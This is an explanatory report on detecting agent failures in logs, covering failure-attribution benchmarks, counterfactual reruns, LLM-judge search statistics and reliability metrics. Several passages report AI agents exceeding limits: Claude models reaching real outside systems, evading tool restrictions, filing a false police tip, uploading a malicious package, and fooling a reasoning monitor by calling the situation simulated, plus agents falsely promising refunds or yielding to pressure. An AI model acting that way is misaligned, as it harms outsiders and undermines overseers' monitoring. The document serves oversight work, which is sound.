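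The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18% on the web searches and 5% on the software repairs when identifying the type and location of errors. Length was part of the problem, since the software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process them. The models were very poor at identifying failures in which an agent lost track of its context or instructions. Seven of the eight had an F1 score at or near zero, and the best reached 0.18 out of 1. This suggests that the shop shouldn't rely on a judge to notice what an agent forgot just by reading the trace.

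*AgentRx* gives the judge more help by first checking every step of the run. The system writes the checks based on the tool descriptions, any company policy and the run so far, then gives the judge a list of violations with the evidence for each. Its benchmark has 170 failed runs, which took people 62.5 hours to annotate. The table compares GPT-5 alone with the best version of the system by the share of runs in which each found the exact step that went wrong.

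| Type of run | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | With AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from older benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The checks helped most with retail runs, where the company policy supplied rules to check against. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried several versions of the system and the best one differed between rows. The score for cloud incidents is high largely because those runs are short. With three steps, a random guess is right a third of the time.

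By October 2026, the best published results on Who&When were much higher. *ReCast* (2026) trains a model to represent root-cause steps differently from other steps. It found the labelled step in 45.4% of runs from automatically generated systems and 33.3% of runs from the carefully built one, compared with at most 25.5% and 8.8% for the three basic methods that Zhang and colleagues tested with GPT-4o. On another dataset, AFTraj-2K, it reached 84.1%, compared with 54.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna reading step by step. Untrained judges still vary widely, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that reading one step at a time found the labelled step in 4% to 44% of runs.

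High scores should be compared with the score of a very simple guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main source of distortion. If annotators usually place the error near the beginning, a program that always answers "step 2" can score well without reading the trace. The study therefore reports how far a method's score exceeds that of such a guess. A team that wants to use one of these systems should make the same comparison on its own traces, because a score of 84% on one dataset and 33% on another is little guide to the score on a third.

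### Testing a cause by rerunning the agent

All but a few of these benchmarks rely on someone reading a finished log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. For example, MAST's creators found that inadequate checking was also common in successful runs. The remedy is to restore the situation just before the suspected step, change one thing, let the agent continue, and compare the outcome with that of a run without the change.

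One rerun is not enough, because a language model may answer differently each time. Suppose an engineer suspects that the reply "already shipped" was too terse. The engineer repeats the last model call of the kettle run 20 times with the original reply, and 20 times with "Not cancelled, and no refund issued." The agent falsely promises a refund 12 times with the original reply and twice with the new one (the counts are invented). The estimated effect is

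12/20 − 2/20 = 50 percentage points

which is good evidence that the wording matters. If the original reply had also led to only two false promises, there would be no sign that the new wording helped, and the customer may simply have been unlucky. An engineer who had tried only the new wording would have seen 18 honest answers and might have credited the change with all of them.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) generates a new version of one step, runs the agent from there and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes, though its validation used only artificial cases with known causes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces an action and credits a diagnosis if the replacement improves the outcome. The paper acknowledges that a repair can work without being at the earliest cause. At the shop, for example, a final check of every message might stop false promises regardless of what caused them.

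Researchers can also create failures whose cause they know. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a successor to Who&When replays the beginning of a run, inserts one error and lets the agent continue. This has produced 12,326 labels that don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a log, although inserted errors may differ from those agents make on their own.

The comparison is valid only if the restored situation matches the original, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a model to keep the test simple. Five copies restored from each saved state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the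 position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. When they restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

Checking the copies against each other would have missed the fault. However, the differences never changed the final result, because the program retried failed calls. Nobody has measured how much such differences affect real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier method that reported how closely its restored runs matched the originals. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats how well the runs match as something to establish before anyone analyses causes.

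A deployed agent's steps are harder to rerun than a simulation's because the outside world has changed since the original run. The last step of the kettle run is fairly easy to rerun because it involves no tools, but the engineer still needs the complete recorded context and the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired. Models that run on a provider's servers may also give different answers to identical requests, so the engineer has to rerun the step several times and compare how often each answer appears.

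Earlier steps are harder to test. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the agent would have done better if it had contacted the warehouse before trying to cancel. A rerun with live tools wouldn't recreate the original situation, because the order system would now return "delivered". In other cases, it could cancel a real order or pay a customer twice. The engineer could feed the agent the recorded results instead, but the log has no result for a request the agent didn't make the first time. A simulated warehouse could answer any request, but the conclusion would depend on how well the simulation matches the real warehouse.

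Editing only the agent's history can also make it contradict the systems the agent uses. If the agent had paid $640 and the engineer changed this to $64 in its history, a copy of the payment system would still show $640. The agent might then react to the contradiction, in which case the result would show nothing about the original error.

Rerunning a whole task is expensive, and the new run may diverge for unrelated reasons. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids part of this problem by editing only the information available at one decision. This can show whether the agent would have chosen a different next step, but not whether the customer would have got the money. To test the effect on refunds, the shop could use the new wording in a random half of its future failed cancellations and compare the refunds customers receive. The comparison would show whether the wording affects refunds in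 general, but not whether the original wording misled the agent in the kettle run.

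## How are large volumes of logs searched for failures and harmful actions?

An engineer can spend a day rerunning the last step of the kettle run, but someone first has to notice that the run needs investigating. A shop whose agent handles 10,000 requests a day stores more than 3.6 million traces a year, far more than its staff could read. Companies therefore search in stages. They apply cheap methods to every run and save expensive ones, especially human review, for a small selection.

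### From fixed rules to human readers

Searches usually start with fixed rules because a program can apply them to every run with very little computation, though each rule finds only the kind of failure its author anticipated. The shop might flag every refund that exceeds the order's price. Such a rule could well find failures, since Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

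User signals can reveal failures that nobody anticipated. The shop would add runs that got a thumbs-down, runs that an employee took over, and runs after which the customer wrote again about the same order. These signals require a person who notices the failure and has a way to report it. If the agent emails a stranger by mistake, the stranger can't see the chat or give it a thumbs-down.

An LLM judge can then apply criteria that require understanding the text, such as whether the agent announced a refund, but this costs more. At two cents per trace, the price of the AgentPex checks, judging a million runs would cost $20,000. To limit the cost, the shop might have the judge read every run in which the agent moved money and a tenth of the rest.

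The shop also draws a random sample from all runs, flagged or not. People read these runs together with the flagged ones, ideally without knowing which are which, because knowing that a judge flagged a run may make them quicker to find fault with it.

It makes sense for reviewers to start with runs where the harm is large and someone can still undo it. If the agent paid out $640 for the $64 kettle this morning, the payment company may be able to stop the transfer today but not next week. Many flagged runs will have the same cause. If the agent promised 240 customers a refund to a new card and the payment tool can't make such refunds, a reviewer can confirm a handful of these runs and report one fault without reading the rest. The shop still has to contact all 240 customers.

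### A thousand harmful runs in a million

Suppose the shop has 1,000,000 runs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its judge flags 90% of the harmful runs (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 runs the judge flags are harmful, a precision of 8.3%, even though the judge sounds accurate. At five minutes per run, one person would need more than 900 hours to read them all, or about five months of full-time work.

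The shop can have a second judge check the flagged runs before any person reads them. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 810 of the harmful runs and about 100 of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 89% and the reading takes 76 hours. But the second judge also discards 90 harmful runs that the first had flagged, so recall falls to 81%.

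It is optimistic to assume that the two judges make independent mistakes, because the harmless runs that confused the first judge are probably confusing in general. For example, the agent may have announced a refund that an employee had made that morning, but the trace doesn't show the refund. If the second judge wrongly confirms half of the first one's false alarms, precision rises only to 14%. Running the same model again with the same instructions is therefore a weak check. A second judge that also sees the payment company's records would be more likely to correct the first one's mistakes.

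The shop could also make the first judge more sensitive and rely on the second to remove the extra false alarms. The last row below assumes a first judge with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| Procedure | Runs left to read | Harmful among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10,890 | 900 | 8.3% | 90% |
| Second judge, independent mistakes | 910 | 810 | 89% | 81% |
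| Second judge, repeats half of the false alarms | 5,805 | 810 | 14% | 81% |
| More sensitive first judge, independent second | 1,382 | 882 | 64% | 88% |

The last option finds almost as many harmful runs as a single judge, with about an eighth as much to read. However, the second judge has to process almost 51,000 runs instead of 10,890.

Some harmful behaviour is much rarer than one run in a thousand. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates from the company's automated monitoring. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions (single replies by the model) got around a restriction, and fewer than 2 in a million were clearly dishonest. These rates include only what the monitoring detected, so the true rates may be higher. If 2 runs in a million were harmful, the shop's single judge would raise more than 5,000 false alarms for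 each harmful run it caught.

### Why the shop also needs a random sample

People who read only the flagged runs won't see the 100 harmful runs that the judge missed, and they can't tell how many it missed. They would have confirmed the same 900 cases if the log had contained 5,000 harmful runs and the judge's recall had been 18%.

A random sample of the unflagged runs can reveal this, but it has to be large. About 1 in 10,000 unflagged runs is harmful, so a sample of 3,000 would probably contain none. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this situation, known as the rule of three. If a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the true rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence:

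3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

A rate of 0.1% would mean 989 harmful runs among the 989,110 unflagged ones. If the shop read 3,000 traces and found no harmful runs, it could say only that it had probably missed fewer than 989 and that the judge's recall was probably above 48%. That would still rule out the log with 5,000 harmful runs.

The shop can find more of the missed cases with the same effort by sampling where harm is more likely. If the harmful runs are all wrong payments, and 100,000 of the unflagged runs contain a payment, then all 100 missed cases are among those 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 of them would contain about three missed cases on average. The shop could estimate the total by multiplying the number it finds by 100,000/3,000.

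This works only if the shop is right about where the harm is. The kettle run contains no payment, so it could never appear in that sample. A smaller sample from the whole log would give such runs some chance of being read. It may also turn up types of failure that the judge's criteria don't cover.

### Four principles for a search

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for analysing benchmark logs. The principles also suit a company that searches its own logs.

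The first step is to decide what the analysis should test, such as whether a benchmark score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability carries over to real use, or whether the agent does anything dangerous during a task. This choice determines how much evidence the analyst needs. At the shop, one confirmed case is enough to show that the agent sometimes promises refunds it hasn't requested, so the search should above all avoid missing cases. Showing that the agent has done this more often since the last update requires reliable counts, so false alarms matter as much as misses.

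Next, the analyst should check that the log contains the information needed to answer the question. A judge needs the agent's full instructions to tell whether the agent cheated, and nobody can relate a behaviour to success without knowing which runs succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues note that these conditions sound obvious, but analyses often stop because the log doesn't meet them. The shortened trace of the kettle run would fail this check.

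The third principle is to get labels that people have checked. Kirgis and colleagues compare the work to a funnel. The analyst starts with a general question, such as "Did the agent mislead the customer?", and reads example traces to find out what could confuse a judge. For instance, an agent may have promised the refund only if the customer returns the kettle. The analyst rewrites the question after each discovery until it becomes a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a run has the property. People then label a balanced selection of runs, and the analyst compares their labels with the judge's. The analyst should hold these runs out when writing the rubric. Otherwise the judge may do well only because the analyst has already added an exception for every case it got wrong.

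A balanced selection works well for estimating recall and the false-positive rate, but the precision measured on it can be very misleading. If people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless runs, the shop's judge should flag about 90 harmful runs and one harmless run. Its precision is 99% in this test but 8.3% in the full log, where harmless runs outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. One false alarm in 100 harmless runs is also too little data to predict the workload reliably. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, or roughly 2,000 to 50,000 false alarms in the full log. Labeling many more harmless runs than harmful ones would narrow this range, and harmless runs are easy to find.

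The fourth principle is to relate the labels to outcomes. The analyst first compares how often the label appears in successful and failed runs, which also tests the rubric. If a supposed failure is more common in successful runs, the rubric or the measure of success may be flawed. At the shop, false promises of refunds might well be more common in "successful" runs if the shop counted a thumbs-up as success.

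To measure how strongly a label goes with an outcome, the analyst can calculate a risk ratio, which divides the outcome's probability in runs with the label by its probability in the others. Suppose the agent apologizes in 200 runs, of which 100 fail, while 490 of the other 9,800 runs fail:

(100/200) / (490/9,800) = 50% / 5% = 10

Runs in which the agent apologizes are ten times as likely to fail as runs in which it doesn't. But the agent probably apologizes because something has already gone wrong, so forbidding apologies would not prevent failures. Kirgis and colleagues recommend controlling statistically for differences between tasks and models, and warn against making causal claims without an experiment.

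One objection to LLM judges is that they bring back the problem they are meant to solve, because someone has to evaluate the judge, and then whatever evaluates the judge. This chain ends with labels from people, who also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge, because looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. The poor results of models that had to find every error in a long trace are consistent with this, but they suggest asking judges narrow questions.

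For a more detailed procedure, Kirgis and colleagues refer readers to a guide by Dubois and colleagues (2026) that divides log analysis into seven steps. Docent, from the research organization Transluce, and Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, are tools for analysing large numbers of transcripts, the written records of what a model received and produced. Kirgis and colleagues used Docent to run GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. They would like such tools to supply tested rubrics, handle the statistics and accept each other's log formats, but they want the analyst to remain responsible for the questions.

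### What Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic has published figures from searches of its own logs for failures and harmful actions. The cases come from evaluations and internal use, so they don't show how often these problems occur when customers use Claude.

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The company had found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had relied on AI agents for the search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts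 for METR, an outside evaluator. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Validating a judge would not have revealed this gap, because a judge's recall applies only to the transcripts it reads. If the shop's judge catches 90% of the harmful runs it reads but the search covers only half of the log, the shop finds about 45% of all harmful runs, assuming harm is equally common in both halves. An analyst should therefore check the list of transcripts against an independent count, such as the number of tests the company paid for.

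Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to read in the second. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. Finding known cases again is a useful test, but with only four cases, a search that catches half of such incidents would still find them all one time in 16. The test is also weaker because Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it set up the search.

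The text of a transcript can also mislead a judge. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident that worried the company most. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems had installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic had also relied on such statements when it reported in July that the models apparently believed their targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

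A judge at the shop could make the same mistake if the agent's reasoning included "The refund has gone through." The judge should look for the payment system's confirmation instead. Judges may also have less reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Seventy-two days in the log

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less severe cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.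 According to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Sizov, 2026), the company found these problems during a review of its models' activity that began in July.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. In a test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model landed on a page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to report seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The page did not describe a perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but "did not rule out form submissions."

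Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was recorded, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

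Several of the usual methods would have had little chance of finding this run. It had no user who could complain, and the people it might have harmed never saw the message. A program that checked only whether the agent followed its explicit instructions might have missed it, because those instructions didn't forbid filling in forms. A rule that flagged every submitted form would have caught it, but would also have flagged many harmless searches, because search boxes are forms. An LLM judge would probably have flagged the run if someone had prompted it to look for false statements to outsiders and given it the text of the page.

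Searches for other problems could easily have missed the Haiku 4.5 case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a search for escapes from the test environment in transcripts of recent tests of unreleased models. Haiku 4.5 had already been released, and its task took place on the open web, so it didn't need to escape.

The case shows that a complete log is of little help until someone reads it. Nian and colleagues include the delay in detecting a violation among their proposed measures, but their formal definition of an auditable system sets no limit on that delay. A system could therefore meet all their conditions while its logs go unread for 72 days. A company that keeps traces for only 30 days would have deleted this one before anyone looked.

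The shop could search its logs sooner without paying more, because its judge costs two cents per trace whether it runs every night or every three months. A nightly search would find the false promise to the kettle customer while a correction could still help, but only a check before the action can prevent the harm. Anthropic now has a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches behaviour like that in the October report.

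A check that blocks actions needs a much lower false-positive rate than one that only flags runs for review. If the shop's judge could end runs, it would cut off 9,990 customers who had done nothing unusual, given its 1% false-positive rate.

### Turning a confirmed failure into a test

Once people have confirmed a failure, engineers can turn it into a regression test, which checks after every change that the fault has not returned. For the kettle run, they would save the customer's message, the prompt and the list of tools, and replace the personal data with invented details. The test would use simulated tools that return "packing" and then "already shipped", so it could not cancel a real order.

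The engineers also need a condition for passing. Many honest answers are possible, so passing shouldn't depend on exact wording. The condition could be that the agent announces a refund only after a successful refund call. The engineers should then run the test on the old version of the agent. If the old version always passes, the test doesn't reproduce the failure.

As with reruns, a single pass is weak evidence that the new version is fixed. If the old version makes the false promise in 12 of 20 attempts and the new version makes it in none, the new version's true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. By the rule of three, the engineers would need about 300 attempts without a false promise to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%.

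A test that is too narrow can also make an agent seem fixed when it isn't. An engineer might tell the agent never to promise a refund after the words "already shipped". The agent would pass a test that used those words, but it might make the same mistake if the tool returned "handed to carrier". The test set should include variations of the tool's reply. It should also include orders that the agent can cancel and refund, because otherwise an agent that refused every refund would get a perfect score.

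After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic similarly began testing models before release on an exercise in which they have to retrieve a hidden piece of information, but because of a configuration error they can only get it by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in this test about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how well the results predict what the models would do to a real system.

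## Can logs show how good an agent is?

A regression test covers only one known fault. A manager who has to decide whether to keep the refund agent, replace it or let it pay larger sums needs to know how good it is overall. People use "good" for at least six different qualities, and in the kettle run the agent did well on some and badly on others.

### Six meanings of "good"

| Quality | The kettle run | What the shop needs from outside the log |
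|---|---|---|
| Task success | Failed: the customer got neither a cancellation nor a refund | Records from the warehouse and the payment company |
| Correctness | Failed: the agent's last message was false | Independent facts, such as where the parcel was |
| Rule-following | Passed the rule that the order must belong to the customer | Nothing, if the log has every field that the rules mention |
| Reliability | Unknown from a single run | Further attempts at the same request |
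| Safety | Minor harm: the shop could still refund the $64 | Reports from anyone the agent harmed |
| User satisfaction | A thumbs-up, then a complaint ten days later | The opinions of customers who left no feedback |

The log is poor evidence of task success because the result is usually in someone else's system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide's example test for a refund agent covers both. A program checks that the refund has the status "processed" and that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid no more than $100. An LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The kettle agent might have scored reasonably well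 for clarity, but it would have failed the check on the refund. Even a refund marked "processed" may not reach the customer, because the bank may reject the transfer a day later.

An agent can succeed while breaking the rules, as happened in most of the AgentPex traces with perfect outcomes. An agent can also fail a test despite producing a good result. Anthropic describes a simulated flight booking in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test counted this as a failure. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer, though an airline might not consider it a success.

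Some outcomes occur only after the run ends, so its log can't record them. A coding agent's log may finish with every test passing, but whether the code is still in use months later depends on what other developers do to it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) had added to 215 open-source projects. With each pull request weighted equally, developers modified the agents' lines at a rate about 17% lower than that for human-written lines in the same projects. This is evidence against the worry that agents write disposable code, though some code may go unmodified because nobody uses it. The study also found that the comparison depends on the agent, on when developers accepted the code and on the method of calculation. Method is also the focus of the subtitle of a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed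 Code* (2026), which is "How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict".

Anthropic's guide lists "ground truth on how agents actually perform" as an advantage of monitoring a live agent, and a lack of "ground truth for grading" as a drawback. Both are right, because a log can be an excellent record of what the agent did but doesn't include correct answers to grade it against.

### What companies measure

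The best evidence on how companies cope with this comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had an agent in regular or pilot use. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's work, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, the true share for human checking could plausibly be between 57% and 86%. The respondents also probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and the field changes so quickly that year-old figures may be out of date.

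Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Some worked in regulated fields without public data, where collecting and labelling examples took months. Others adapted the agent so much for each client that no standard test would fit.

All the interviewed teams that used LLM judges combined them with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each answer. Experts then read the answers with low scores, plus a random sample of the rest to catch cases where the judge was confident but wrong.

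Companies also tend to measure what is easy to measure. In the survey, 80% gave higher productivity as a reason for using an agent, and the interviewed teams commonly measured it by the time a task took. Mistakes are harder to measure. One team, whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, learned how well the agent worked only from later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. Only 39% of the surveyed practitioners compared their agent with the software or staff that would otherwise do the work. Even if the others know how often their agent fails, they may not know whether the alternative would fail less often.

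### Success once and success every time

When Pan and colleagues asked about priorities, the most common answer (38%) was core technical performance, which includes reliability. A success rate alone doesn't show how reliable an agent is. Suppose two agents each succeed in 75% of attempts. One has a 75% chance on every task, while the other always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 50% chance on the rest. The second is easier to work with, because the shop can give it the tasks it always completes and keep the others for its staff.

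A measure called pass^5 captures this difference. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks:

first agent: 0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

second agent: (1⁵ + 0.5⁵) / 2 ≈ 52%

It is easy to confuse with pass@5, the probability of at least one success in five attempts, which is 99.9% for the first agent. Pass@5 is useful if a programmer can pick the best of five drafts, but a customer who wants a refund gets one attempt.

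To estimate pass^5, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for the task is the share of all possible groups of five attempts that contain only successes:

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from n. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, this gives 56/252, or 22%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further and try to measure reliability separately from success. They divide it into four parts: consistency, robustness to changes such as a reworded request, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is

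(2p − 1)²

Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half of the time. An agent that fails every task therefore has perfect consistency, so consistency is hard to interpret without the success rate. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their results predate the strongest models of late 2026.

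The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. The separate safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. This score can also hide serious harm, because an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. An operator would be wise to count serious incidents as well.

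Consistency is hard to measure from a deployment log because each customer asks once. The shop could group similar requests, but then differences between customers would look like inconsistency in the agent. It could instead run the kettle request many times with simulated tools, as benchmarks do.

### What the logs of an airline benchmark revealed

Benchmark answer keys can be wrong, as Kirgis and colleagues showed with τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which a simulated customer asks an agent to book, change or cancel flights. The agent has access to a database and must follow a policy document. The 13 agents in the study averaged 20.8% on pass^5, the usual score.

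Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and tasks on which more capable agents did worse than weaker ones. Either pattern suggests a faulty task. For failed runs, they gave LLM judges the instructions, the log and the official answer, and asked them whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Then they checked every task by hand.

They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a seat-upgrade tool that changed only the price. Without these tasks, average pass^5 rose to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the agents scored about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

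Part of that rise comes from the method. Leaving out the tasks that agents fail most often would raise the score on any test, and a search that starts from failures is unlikely to find tasks that count wrong answers as correct. But the errors seem real. An Amazon team that had checked the same benchmark by hand flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25. Other benchmarks have had similar errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed faults in the test and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

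The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for an exception to the policy. An LLM judge counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. A company that chose between them by score alone could have picked GPT-4 Turbo, which customers would soon learn to pressure into breaking policy.

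Thirteen tasks are too few to establish the exact ratio, and both models are old. The logs also come from a benchmark in which a language model played the customers. Real customers may push more or less, and a shop has no answer key for their requests. The study shows that a score can mislead in both directions, but it doesn't measure how any deployed agent performs.

### Three objections to reading the logs

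Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to their case for analysing logs. One is that the solution to faulty benchmarks is to design better ones. They reply that no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The airline study supports the objection more than the reply, since careful designers could have avoided a broken upgrade tool. But people had been using the benchmark with these errors in it, and the logs helped to find them. In practice, therefore, it is hard to separate designing better benchmarks from reading logs.

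Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test predicts little. This is convincing for benchmarks but weaker for a deployed agent, because a refund that has reached the customer is already the result the shop wanted. Anthropic also advises developers to grade what an agent produced instead of the path it took, since agents often find valid routes that nobody expected. But the shop also wants to know whether the agent will handle next month's refunds correctly. If the agent paid the right customer without checking who was asking, only the log would show that it might pay the wrong person next time.

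The last objection is that judges can be as unreliable as the agents and expensive to run on logs of a million tokens. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a judge has to read each log only a few times, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than paying for extra runs. Their results partly support this. GPT-5 flagged 35 airline tasks as faulty and was right about 23, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 and was right about 24. The judges missed very little, but about a third of what they flagged was fine. People can check everything when there are 50 tasks, but not when there are 10,000 runs a day, so the shop has to estimate how often its judge is wrong.

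### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the shop's runs as failures. Its recall is 80% and its specificity, the share of successful runs that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 95%. The flagged runs consist of real failures and false alarms:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges:

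true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

= (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

Three in five flagged runs are false alarms. In 1,000 runs, 40 would fail and 960 would succeed. The judge would flag 32 of the failures and 48 of the successes, for a total of 80 runs, or 8%.

The result is sensitive to the specificity. The same formula gives 2.7% if the specificity is 94%, and 5.3% if it is 96%. People would have to label about 1,800 successful runs to know the specificity to within one percentage point. If they instead labelled 1,800 randomly chosen runs and counted the failures, they would know the failure rate to within about 0.9 points without using the judge. The correction therefore saves work mainly when the shop labels runs once and reuses the result for months.

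If the flagged rate is below the judge's false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero in such cases. It used GPT-5.4 as the judge to compare pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, and it has to assume that the judge was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs, although people had labelled only 164.

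That assumption is risky when comparing two agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of measuring a judge's accuracy on one model's answers and applying it to another's. The formula divides by recall plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so a small value magnifies every error. On biology questions, one judge had a value of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In that subject, using the same correction for both models ranked the better one as worse, with high confidence.

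The shop could make the same mistake after an update. Say the new version of the agent fails in 5% of runs instead of 4%, but writes so smoothly that the judge now catches only 40% of the failures. The judge flags

0.40 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 6.75%

and the formula, with the old recall of 80%, turns this into 2.3%. The shop would conclude that failures had fallen by almost half when they had risen by a quarter. To prevent this, people have to label some runs from every new version.

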